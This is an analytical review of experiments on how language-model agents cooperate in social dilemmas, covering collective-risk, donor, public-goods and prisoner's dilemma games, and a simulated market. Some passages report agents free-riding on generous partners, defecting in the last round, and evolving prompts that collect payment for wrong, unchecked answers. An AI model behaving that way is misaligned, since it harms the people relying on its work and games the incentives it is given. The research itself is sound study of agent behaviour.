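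That doesn't rule out recall, because the models often recognised the disguised game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its reasoning summaries for the number game, so it could have used what it remembered. With 5 added, it named the game in only 26% of summaries and still played almost perfectly, which is better evidence of reasoning. It may have recognised the game more often than that, since a model can recognise a game without naming it.

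Tic-tac-toe involves no cooperation, and every position has a correct answer. The results of disguising a prisoner's dilemma are harder to interpret, because the literature on the game recommends defecting in a single round and cooperating in many repeated games. A model working from memory could therefore do either, and a persona or framing might only determine which advice it recalls.

### What sensitivity to wording rules out

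Bullet points affected the moves of GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so at least in these prompts, the models did not respond only to the payoffs, the history and the chance of another round. A high cooperation rate from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a model's general tendency to cooperate.

The format may change what a model thinks its goal is, and the model may then pursue that goal sensibly, so the effect of wording doesn't show that the models merely imitate text. If "competitive" means finishing ahead of the other player, defecting is the right move, because a player who always defects can never end up behind. Wording can also affect whether a model reasons at all, or which considerations it notices.

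Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in both sets of experiments. Its cooperation fell from 85% to 2% when matches became short, and by about 36 points when the researchers rewrote its persona. It responded to both incentives and layout, so strategy and habit can both help explain a single model's behavior. Varying match length and persona format together would show whether Gemini stops cooperating in short matches with every format. If it does so only with some, the tournament result depends on the prompt.

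## A collective-risk game that separates habit from calculation

A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may be acting out of habit, or it may be giving some weight to its partner's points. The two are hard to tell apart because cooperating always helps the partner, but in a collective-risk game a contribution sometimes helps nobody. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game to test whether five models adjust their contributions to the stakes and to the other players.

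### The rules and the switch at one half

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a single lottery for the whole group wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. Contributions are not refunded in either case. The fair share is an equal split of the target, which is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

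Suppose the group either gives nothing or gives exactly 120. At p = 0.1, giving nothing leaves each player with an expected 0.9 × 40 = 36 units, compared with a certain 20 if everyone gives the fair share. At p = 0.9, giving nothing leaves only 0.1 × 40 = 4 units, again compared with 20. The two plans are equally good when

(1 − p) × 40 = 20, so p = 1/2.

Below one half, the group earns the most on average by giving nothing. Above it, the group should reach the target exactly.

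If a player must give x units in total for the group to reach exactly 120, that player keeps 40 − x by giving them and expects to keep 40 × (1 − p) by giving nothing. Giving is worthwhile only if x is at most 40p. At p = 0.1 that is 4 units, and six players giving 4 each would raise only 24. Six players giving 40p each would raise 240p, so reaching the target can be a Nash equilibrium only if p is at least one half. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium at every risk below 100%, because one player alone can add at most 40 units to the pool.

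Players in a high-risk game therefore have to trust one another to contribute, and narrowly missing the target leaves them worse off than giving nothing. If everyone gives 18 units at p = 0.9 and the group falls short, each player expects to keep 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 units, compared with 4 if no one had given anything.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a model of climate change and had students play it for real money. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, note that people gave more when the risk was high but that many groups still narrowly missed the target.

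### Five models playing against copies

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers. They chose models a company might plausibly use to run many agents, rather than each developer's strongest model. For Qwen and Grok, they used versions without extended reasoning. Six copies of each model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0% to 100%.

The prompt called the pool a "climate account" and the loss a "disaster", and stated that the group's contributions "must" reach 120. It gave the player no individual goal but mentioned the equal split twice. It listed every past contribution but not their total.

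The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40 units. The last two columns cover all eleven risk levels. "Earnings lost" is the share of the best possible expected earnings that the model did not get.

| | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Games reaching 120 | Earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
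| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen gave about the fair share at every positive risk. Their average contributions at low and high risk differed by at most 0.2 units, whereas the best plan for the group changes by 20 units. Grok gave much more than the others. It gave 6.2 units more at 90% risk than at 10%, but only 1.9 more when the researchers ran the same prompt again. These differences are weak evidence that Grok responds to risk, because its contributions vary so much and each condition had only ten games.

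At 90% risk, Claude, Gemini and Grok groups reached the target every time, compared with half of the student groups. But they also reached it every time at 10% risk, where success left each player with at most about 20 units instead of an expected 36. The models coordinated better than the students, but the students' results depended more on the level of risk. A group that misses the target may still have given a lot, so the students didn't necessarily play well at low risk.

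The success rate also doesn't measure how much the groups wasted. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini agents kept 20 units each and Grok agents only 5. On average, the pool in Grok's games reached 120 around round seven, and each agent then gave another 13 units.

Qwen failed in a different way. Its agents gave 2 units in almost every move of the first nine rounds, and then 95% of them gave nothing in the tenth. All 110 of its groups would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its ninth move. Defecting in the last round is correct in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, but here it can greatly reduce an agent's expected payoff. An agent that has given 18 units still holds 22. If 2 more units would complete the target, the agent keeps 20 by giving them and expects 22 × (1 − p) by withholding them, which is less than 20 whenever the risk p is above 1/11,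 or about 9%.

Each copy's decision could still be a best response to the others, because if the other five are about to stop, the pool stays at 108 and one agent can't supply the missing 12 units. Self-play therefore can't show whether Qwen was anticipating its copies' moves or following a routine.

GPT's contributions depended more on the state of the pool. Across all games with the original prompt, it skipped the last contribution in 2% of cases when the group needed it, and in 53% of cases when the others' fair shares would have been enough. Skipping in the second case is sensible for one agent, but the group can fall short if all six copies do it. GPT groups that entered the last round ahead of schedule reached the target in 27% of games, compared with 92% for groups exactly on schedule.

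### Contributions that help nobody

A very cautious player would give the same amount at every positive risk, so a model that does this isn't necessarily acting out of habit. Suppose a player values savings of w units at w to the power 0.15. Doubling the savings from 20 to 40 then makes them worth only 11% more to the player, and a 10% chance of losing everything cancels that gain.

Economists describe this attitude with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which is 0 for a player who cares only about the average payoff and 0.85 in this example. A player prefers a certain 20 units to a gamble on 40 if

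γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1 / (1 − p)).

At 10% risk, the threshold coefficient is 0.85. A player with a coefficient of 1 or more would prefer the certain 20 units at any positive risk, because such a player treats losing everything as infinitely bad. Concern for the other players' savings could also lead a player to give.

Neither explanation works when the risk is zero. Everyone's savings are then safe whatever happens to the pool, and nobody receives what goes into it. Each contributed unit simply disappears, so contributing is a dominated action even for a player who cares about the group. The same is true whenever the outcome is already settled, because the pool has either reached 120 or can no longer reach it. (At 100% risk, a player in a group that can no longer succeed will lose everything anyway, so contributing makes no difference.)

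At zero risk, all 240 Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok agents contributed something. GPT gave nothing at zero risk and its usual 20 units at 10% risk, so its contribution depended on whether there was any risk, but not on how large the risk was.

These results fit the definition of a default, but they don't show why the models behave this way. The prompt stated that contributions "must" reach 120 and did not say what the player wanted, so a model could reasonably have treated the target as its goal.

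### Changing the prompt

Huynh and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompt in neutral language, changing the climate account to a "shared account" and the group's target to a "threshold". In another version, they kept the neutral language and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions per player.

| | No risk, original | No risk, neutral | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
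|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The neutral language made little difference at zero risk, so words such as "must" and "disaster" were not the main cause of the giving. The selfish goal nearly eliminated giving by Claude and Gemini. These two models can stop giving when there is nothing to protect, but they did so only when prompted to care about their own money.

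Under the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini still gave the fair share at 10% risk, which could reflect either a default or strong risk aversion. GPT was the only model that gave little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. The 7.7 units it gave at low risk were still wasted, because none of those groups reached the target. Qwen gave slightly more at high risk than at low risk but never reached the target, and Grok kept giving more than the fair share.

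The researchers tried only one wording of the selfish goal, and only in self-play. They did not test a prompt that told players to maximise the group's total earnings. A player with that goal should also give nothing at zero risk, so such a test would show whether Claude and Gemini need a selfish goal to stop giving or just a clear one.

The hints about an equal split did not cause the giving either. When the researchers removed them, no model gave significantly less, and Gemini still gave 2 units in almost every round. Qwen's average contribution rose from about 18 units to 35. Its groups now reached the target every time but gave so much that their expected earnings fell by half.

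Some of the models' habits depended heavily on wording, as in the prisoner's dilemma with rewritten personas. One paraphrase of the rules lowered Grok's average contribution from 35.1 units to 20.6. The share of Qwen agents that gave nothing in the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across prompts. The other models' average contributions were much more stable unless the prompt stated a selfish goal.

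### Correct answers that didn't change play

The models might have contributed at low risk because they couldn't do the arithmetic. To check this, Huynh and colleagues repeated the self-play games at 10%, 50% and 90% risk and questioned one agent in each game, using separate calls so that the answers never entered the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly.

In the more important question, the model had to identify which of two plans for the whole game gives the higher average payoff. In plan A, the player gives 2 units every round, the group reaches the target and the player keeps 20 units. In plan B, the player gives nothing, the group misses the target and the player keeps 40 units unless the disaster strikes.

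Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time, GPT 84% and Grok 46%. In the first half of the games with 10% risk, 97% of the answers from Claude, Gemini and GPT were that giving nothing earns more. Yet the agents that answered gave an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen answered at every risk level that giving nothing earns more, but it still gave 18 units.

This resembles the gap between belief and action in simpler games, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model knew its best response. The question stated both outcomes and asked only for a comparison, whereas a player has to work out how the others will behave. A risk-averse player could also answer correctly and still choose the certain 20 units. The researchers did not ask the question at zero risk, where risk aversion could not explain a mismatch between answer and choice.

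The prompt format may also have contributed, because it told the model to output only its decision, which discourages it from writing out its reasoning. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed far less in a public goods game when it had to write out its reasoning first, so stronger reasoning models might connect the arithmetic to their choices more often. They might also free-ride where a contribution is needed.

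### Partners with fixed rules

When a model plays with copies of itself, its best response depends on what the copies do. Huynh and colleagues removed this complication by having one model play with five simple programs in 1,000 games, at risk levels from 10% to 90%. Each program always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average from the previous round. The copying programs also gave 2 every time, because a single model could not move the average far enough to change which allowed amount was nearest.

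The researchers found the best responses by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves:

- **Partners that always give 0.** The model can add at most 40 units, so the group can't reach 120. The best response is to give nothing.
- **Partners that always give 4.** They contribute 200 units without any help, so the best response is again to give nothing.
- **Partners that give 2.** They contribute 100 units, and the model decides whether the group succeeds. The best response is to give nothing below 50% risk and exactly 20 units above it.

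The models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 they did so by giving the fair share. They never went a whole game without giving anything, although that was a best response in most of the conditions.

A model that doesn't know its partners' rules has a reason to give a little early on, so this count is somewhat harsh. That reason doesn't justify contributions made after the outcome was settled. With both the most and the least generous partners, the outcome was usually settled by the end of round six. Partners that always give 4 have contributed 120 units by then. If the partners give nothing, the pool holds at most 24 units after round six, and six players can add at most 96 more. The group can then reach 120 only if the model has given the maximum in all six rounds.

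The table shows how many units the model gave per game after that point.

| | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT almost always stopped giving when it could no longer help reach the target, so they were not blindly repeating a move. Claude and Gemini behaved as though their goal was to reach the target, even when it was not worth what they had to give.

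Qwen and Grok kept giving. Arithmetic errors could explain some of this, since the models had to add up the pool themselves. But Grok's total depended mostly on its first move, which it made before it had any information about its partners. It opened with 4 units in about half of its games and then mostly repeated its opening.

These games also help explain Qwen's behaviour in the last round. Its partners had given 2 units in every previous round, so Qwen had no reason to expect them to stop. In 47 of 50 games, it still gave 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, leaving the pool exactly 2 units short. It did this at both high and low risk, which looks much more like a routine than a response to its partners.

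In games with partners that always gave the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in giving by Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen. The probability of disaster, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. For a player that always chose the best response, it would explain half of the variation.

### One late defector

Gemini agents give exactly their fair share, so they don't make up for a member who gives less. In mixed groups at 10%, 50% and 90% risk, five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups always reached it. Five GPT agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in 9 of 30. Groups of five Claude or five Grok agents with one Qwen agent succeeded every time, because Claude and Grok gave more than their fair share and covered the shortfall.

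Behavior that is wasteful in self-play can therefore protect a mixed group. A single Grok agent helped five Qwen agents reach the target in 25 of 30 games. A designer selecting for efficiency in self-play would have chosen Gemini over Claude, but Claude was much better at surviving a late defector.

Huynh and colleagues calculated that 298 of the 323 failed groups that included Qwen would have succeeded if Qwen had given 2 units instead of nothing in the last round. This calculation is fairly reliable because the other agents had no later round in which to react.

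Generous partners also encouraged free-riding. With five Grok agents in the group, GPT gave 10.5 units, Gemini 14.6 and Claude 16.1. Claude and Gemini mostly saved money by stopping once the pool reached 120, while GPT gave less from the start. All three earned more than the Grok agents in their groups.

### Selection depends on the size of the population

The player who gives less always comes out ahead of the others in the same group, even if its defection ruins everyone. Two players in one group face the same lottery, so the difference in their expected earnings depends only on what they gave:

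earnings of A − earnings of B = c × (B's contribution − A's contribution),

where c is 1 if the group reached the target and 1 − p if it did not. At 90% risk, a Qwen agent with five Gemini agents earned an average of 9.5 units and its partners 9.2. In a group of only Gemini agents, each would have earned 20. The defector lost more than half of what it could have had, but it still beat its neighbours.

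Whether selection rewards such a defector depends on whom it competes with. Huynh and colleagues used the measured earnings to simulate a population in which agents tend to copy the model of a higher earner. If an agent considers copying another that earns Δ units more, it does so with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Occasionally one agent switches to a new model, which either spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next new model appears. The result is the long-run share of time that each model makes up the whole population.

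If the population is a single group of six, Qwen has the largest share, at 89% when the risk is 10%, 66% when it is 50% and 47% when it is 90%. At 90% risk, selection lowers the expected success rate to 47%, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random.

In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, Gemini instead takes almost the entire share at 50% and 90% risk. The case of a single Qwen agent in a population of N shows why. Each Gemini agent has a 5 / (N − 1) chance of being in the Qwen agent's group. At 90% risk, a Gemini agent earns 9.2 units if it is in that group and 20 if it is not.

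| Population | Average for Gemini agents | Single Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 18.1 | 9.5 |

Adding one agent reverses the order, because some Gemini agents then earn money in groups that Qwen has not ruined. In the full simulation, which also includes groups with several Qwen agents, Gemini takes the lead at a population of seven when the risk is 90% and eight when it is 50%.

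At 10% risk, Qwen wins in both population sizes. Players who miss the target lose only a tenth of their remaining savings on average, so the few units that Qwen saves matter more. Agents in an all-Qwen population still do poorly, earning 19.5 units each, compared with 36 for players who give nothing, but all five models give something at that risk.

The winner also depends on which models compete. Without Qwen, GPT wins in the single group at all three risk levels. Without Gemini, GPT wins in the larger population at 50% and 90% risk. All the earnings come from games with the original prompt, so a different wording could also change the winner if it changed how often Qwen stops in the last round.

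Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated the same game but allowed new strategies to appear, which is closer to experiments that let agents' prompts or strategies evolve. At 10% risk, contributions quickly fell to zero, as expected from the arithmetic at the start. At 90% risk, most groups reached the target, but players who spread their fair share evenly over the rounds soon lost out to players who gave nothing in the first half and all of it in the second. Waiting lets a player see what the others have given before committing its own money. None of the five language models played this way, so Gemini's success in the larger population may depend on not facing such a rival.

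## Selection over generations in the donor game and its successors

Huynh and colleagues calculated which of five existing models would spread in the collective-risk game, but none of the models could change how it played. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let the strategies change. Over ten generations, the most successful agents passed their strategies on to newcomers, who rewrote them.

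### How the donor game works

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. In every round the program forms six pairs, each with a donor and a recipient. The donor decides how many units to give up, and the recipient receives twice that number. Agents switch roles each round. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the agents aren't told this. They are prompted to maximise their own final total and told that the best-performing half will survive.

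A donor who gives 10 units loses 10, while the recipient, a rival for survival, gains 20, so a donor who considers only the current round should give nothing. But if everyone gives, everyone gets rich, because agents can pass on what they have received. The table shows the average final total if every donor always gives the same share of what it holds.

| Share given each time | Average units after 12 rounds |
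|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by these final totals, which exaggerate differences in generosity. A group that gives 75% instead of 50% ends up almost nine times as rich.

Giving can pay for a selfish agent if other agents later reward it, which theorists call indirect reciprocity. In the simplest version, donors help only those who have helped others. If helping costs c and is worth b to the recipient, and a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q, this rule can hold off free-riders when

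q × b > c.

Since gifts double here, b is twice c, and donors need to know the record more than half the time.

The weakness of the simple rule is that an agent that gives to everybody does just as well as one that refuses free-riders, so indiscriminate givers can spread until free-riders have plenty of victims again. Rules that last must treat a refusal as justified if the agent who was refused had a bad record. To judge that, a donor needs to know how the recipient's past partners had behaved. The prompt therefore describes a chain of up to three gifts: what the recipient gave in the last round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and what that partner's own partner had given one round earlier.

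Each generation plays the game twice, with the roles reversed the second time, because whoever receives in the last round has an advantage. The six agents with the most units survive. Six newcomers then read the survivors' strategies and scores, are told to modify this advice, and each write a new strategy in one sentence.

Vallinder and Hughes designed the pairings so that no agent would meet the same partner twice, which would rule out returning favours directly. But agents must have met some partners again, because alternating roles leave each agent only six possible partners over 12 rounds. Donors see only the last few rounds, though, so returned favours probably mattered little.

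### What ten generations did to three models

The experiment compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all from 2024, with five runs each. Average resources rose over the generations with Claude and fell with GPT-4o. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then fell sharply. The totals reached the thousands with Claude and the hundreds with Gemini, but stayed in the tens with GPT-4o, less than a group would earn by always giving 25%.

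However, only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. First-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum of initial generosity to avoid sliding into defection. Five runs are too few to establish this, since the three successful runs would have the three most generous starts one time in ten by chance.

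Strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude agent in the first generation opened by giving 40%, while one from the tenth opened with 62%. The later agent then gave a weighted average of the three gifts in the chain plus 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%, and much less to recipients who had given under 24%. GPT-4o's opening gift shrank instead, from 20% in one early strategy to 6% in a late one.

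Claude's later strategy looks sophisticated, but a moderate free-rider could exploit it. Suppose everyone else follows the rule and gives the maximum of 89%. The latest gift counts for 76% of the average and the two older ones for 24%. An agent that gives only 64% then receives

0.76 × 64% + 0.24 × 89% + 19% = 89%.

An agent that keeps an extra quarter of its holdings can still receive as much as a fully generous agent, so it faces no penalty. The newcomers in these runs apparently did not find such strategies in time, but the search was short, with six newcomers in each of ten generations.

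Multiplying gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 did not alter the direction of change for any model. Showing donors one past gift instead of three weakened the rise with Claude and removed Gemini's small gains. This fits the theory that donors need to know whether a refusal was justified, but agents shown a longer chain of gifts also learn more about how generous the group is, which could also explain the result.

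GPT-4o agents sometimes keep cooperating under selection. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* had 50 GPT-4o agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks, using strategies written in English, French or Hindi. Over 100 generations of copying and mutating these strategies, cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, although its stability varied. Unlike donors in the donor game, who have to rely on second-hand information, these players can respond to their own partner's defection.

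### Punishment that hardly anyone used

In another version of the donor game, a donor could punish the recipient instead of donating, by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Compared with the original game, Claude's average resources rose, Gemini's fell substantially and GPT-4o's barely changed. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%.

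Each model had 7,200 encounters over five runs of ten generations, with two games per generation, so Claude's punishment rate amounts to about four punishments in total, too few to have disciplined many free-riders. The threat of punishment may have deterred them, or the extra paragraph in the prompt may have led Claude to write different strategies. The higher average could also be luck, because Claude's results varied greatly between runs even without punishment, and one or two more successful runs out of five would raise the average considerably.

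Gemini's loss is easier to explain. Each unit an agent spends on punishment destroys three units in all, and it also replaces a gift that would have increased the group's total.

### Did selection cause the change?

A trend over generations can arise without selection. Suppose survivors were chosen at random, regardless of their success, but every newcomer wrote a strategy 8 percentage points more generous than the survivors' average. Newcomers make up half of each generation, so average giving would rise by 4 points a generation, from 50% in the first to 86% in the tenth.

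Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. In the best Claude run, where the average share given rose by 4.35% per generation, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. In the best GPT-4o run, they were often less generous. The survivors were the more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and only two of the GPT-4o run, which is some evidence for selection as well. But six out of nine or ten generations is close to what chance would produce.

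If generous agents earn more, cooperation can last under competition, but if Claude is just rewriting advice to be more generous, cooperation may disappear once a different model, or a person trying to make money, writes the prompts. An experiment could test which explanation is right by choosing survivors at random and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Selection without strategy in a simulated market

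Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer multiplication problems involving five-digit numbers. They differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each receives. The agents don't play a social dilemma, and they never trade or talk.

Every agent starts with a balance of 1,000 and earns 100 per answer, right or wrong. In one market, an agent loses 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it loses 1 for each token it writes and nothing for mistakes. When an agent's balance drops below zero, the program removes it and picks one of the five most profitable agents as a parent. A separate call to the same model rewrites the parent's prompt "with variation", and a new agent starts with the result. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model is told the payment rule,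 and the agents get no feedback and have no memory. The control has no payments, and the program removes two random agents each round and copies random survivors.

Each market and the control had ten runs of 25 rounds. At the start, an average agent answers with 37% accuracy and uses 309 tokens a question. It would lose about 215 a round to fines in one market and about 209 a round to token charges in the other, so it would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either.

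| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the token market, accuracy collapsed even though the rules did not reward wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers, so prompts that saved tokens also produced mistakes. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

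The control changes the estimate of selection's effect in both markets. Compared with the first round, selection appears to have raised accuracy by 57 points in one market and lowered it by 27 in the token market. But accuracy also rose by 29 points in the control, which had no selection, apparently because the rewriting model tends to add instructions to be careful. Compared with the control's last round, selection raised accuracy by only 27 points in the first market and lowered it by 57 in the token market.

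The control's rise in accuracy is uncertain because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each market's final accuracy differed significantly from the control's. Drift could account for the extra tokens in the market with fines, since that difference was not significant.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that written working improves accuracy, so the direction of the result is not surprising. The market is also unrealistic because it pays for answers that nobody checks. Still, the experiment suggests a third explanation for agents' behaviour, besides strategy and habit. An agent may behave in a way that looks selfish, such as taking payment for useless answers, because competitors with other prompts have gone bankrupt. Cooperation could disappear in the same way if helping other agents takes tokens and nobody pays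 for the help.

### When individual and group selection disagree

In the donor game, agents competed for survival against other members of their own society. Selection can also act on whole groups, for example if a company compares several teams of agents and copies the best team. The two kinds of selection can favour opposite behaviour even when the payoffs are identical.

For example, two groups of four could play a public goods game in which each player keeps or contributes one point, and each contribution gives half a point to every member of the contributor's group.

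| | Group A: 3 cooperators, 1 defector | Group B: 1 cooperator, 3 defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Each cooperator earns | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Each defector earns | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Whole group earns | 7 | 5 |

Within each group, the defectors earn one point more than the cooperators. If players leave copies in proportion to their own earnings, the four cooperators earn 5 of the 12 points, and their share of the population falls from 50% to 42%. If whole groups leave copies in proportion to their total, group A makes up 7/12 of the next generation and group B 5/12. The cooperators' share then rises to 54%, or to 75% if only group A survives.

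Both processes can operate together. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, a model of how human norms evolve, has groups replicate first and individuals reproduce afterwards. With this order, if only group A in the example survives the first step, the share of cooperators rises to 75% and then falls to 64%, still higher than at the start. If groups instead replicate in proportion to their earnings, the share rises to 54% and then falls to 42%, the same as under individual selection alone, so mild competition between groups isn't enough to preserve cooperation here.

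Group selection also requires groups to differ. If each group had two cooperators and two defectors, both groups would earn 6 points, and copying whole groups would not change the share of cooperators. Chance produces large differences between small groups, but these differences shrink as groups get larger. When groups are formed at random from a population with equal numbers of each type, the share of cooperators typically deviates from 50% by 25 percentage points in a group of four and by about 6 in a group of 64.

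### Strategies written as code

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that group size had a large effect. They had a model describe a strategy for the whole game and then translate it into a Python program, rather than asking the model for every move. A person can inspect such a program before using it, and hundreds of programs can play one another with little computation. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had earlier used whole-game strategies for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, with aggressive, cooperative and neutral instructions.

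The 2026 experiment used three games of 20 rounds, in which players see only how many of them cooperated in the previous round:

- **A public goods game**, with the payoffs of the example above when four people play.
- **A collective-risk game**, in which everyone gets 2 points in any round where at least half the group contributes. Unlike in the version by Huynh and colleagues, each round is settled separately.
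- **A shared resource**, which recovers fully if everyone harvests with restraint but disappears for good if everyone harvests intensively in the first round.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game under a "Collective" instruction and 512 under a "Selfish" one, for a total of 9,216. The instructions used synonyms, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for Selfish, so that the results would not depend on a single word.

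Group outcomes differed substantially between models when each model's strategies played one another. The effect of the same instruction also varied by model. Gemini's Collective and Selfish strategies were the least distinct in all three games, so asking for a considerate agent would change Gemini's behaviour less than that of the other two models.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, and the program drew a strategy to match. After a few games, a user compared earnings with a random peer and sometimes copied both the peer's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% when the two had earned the same and rose to 73% when the peer's lead was the largest possible. Luck therefore played a large part in each decision, and only a consistent advantage would spread.

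In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games and the groups' total earnings ended up low. In groups of four, many Collective users remained in two of the games. Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains this, because small groups differ more from one another by chance, and users in a lucky group earn more and get copied.

However, chance differences alone are a weak explanation in the public goods game, because a player who always defects in randomly formed groups of four still expects half a point a round more than one who always contributes. Group size also affects how much a contributor gets back, which is half of each contribution in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Reciprocity is also easier in small groups, because a strategy that cooperates only when enough others do can respond to one defector among four, whereas one among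 64 hardly changes the count. Reciprocity could therefore have protected the Collective users in small groups without any selection between groups.

This result does not contradict the collective-risk game, in which a larger population favoured a model that reached the target over one that let its group down. In that game the population grew while groups stayed at six players, whereas here the groups grew while the population stayed at 512. Cooperators can benefit from having more players to compare with, but they do worse when more players share the loss from each defection.

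Imitation in this simulation spreads attitudes that users chose, and the models' own tendencies matter only through the programs they write. The strategies were also fixed in advance, and agents could not talk, build reputations or exclude a defector. Nor did they have contracts or mediators, which Tewolde and colleagues found most effective at securing cooperation between capable models. The experiment shows what selection does in a large group with none of these, a common situation for agents that share a service without knowing about each other.

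### Rivalry between teams

Competition between groups might also raise cooperation without replacing any agents, if it gives members a reason to help their own side. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a theory that repeated interaction and rivalry between groups, neither of which is enough alone, together lead people to cooperate even with someone they have just met.

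Six agents, all copies of one small model, played prisoner's dilemmas with points of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and neutral names for the actions. Either player could end a match early. There were three conditions:

| | Matches | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | All 15 pairs, no teams | Highest personal score |
| Rivalry only | 9 pairs, each with players from opposing teams of three | Highest group score |
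| Both | All 15 pairs, including 6 between teammates | Highest group and personal score |

Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 Reasoning agents cooperated most in the combined condition, both overall and in the first round against an unidentified opponent. Cogito 14B was an exception, cooperating especially often under rivalry alone. Tonini and Galke suggest that this model understood the game less well.

Several features of the design besides rivalry could explain this result. One is that the stated goal changes along with the condition. An agent that wants a high group score should always cooperate with a teammate, because cooperating earns the team 6 points instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects. Matches between teammates, which occur only in the combined condition, therefore pose no social dilemma for such an agent.

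Adding matches with teammates raises the average cooperation rate even if agents treat outsiders as before. If agents always cooperate with teammates and cooperate with outsiders 30% of the time, their overall rate is 30% under rivalry alone, where they meet only outsiders. In the combined condition, 6 of the 15 matches are with teammates, so the rate becomes 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 30% = 58%, assuming all matches last equally long.

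The first-round measure has the same problem. The prompt hides the opponent's identity and team in that round, but two of an agent's five possible opponents are teammates in the combined condition, while none are under rivalry alone. An agent in the combined condition could therefore cooperate more simply because its unknown opponent might be a teammate.

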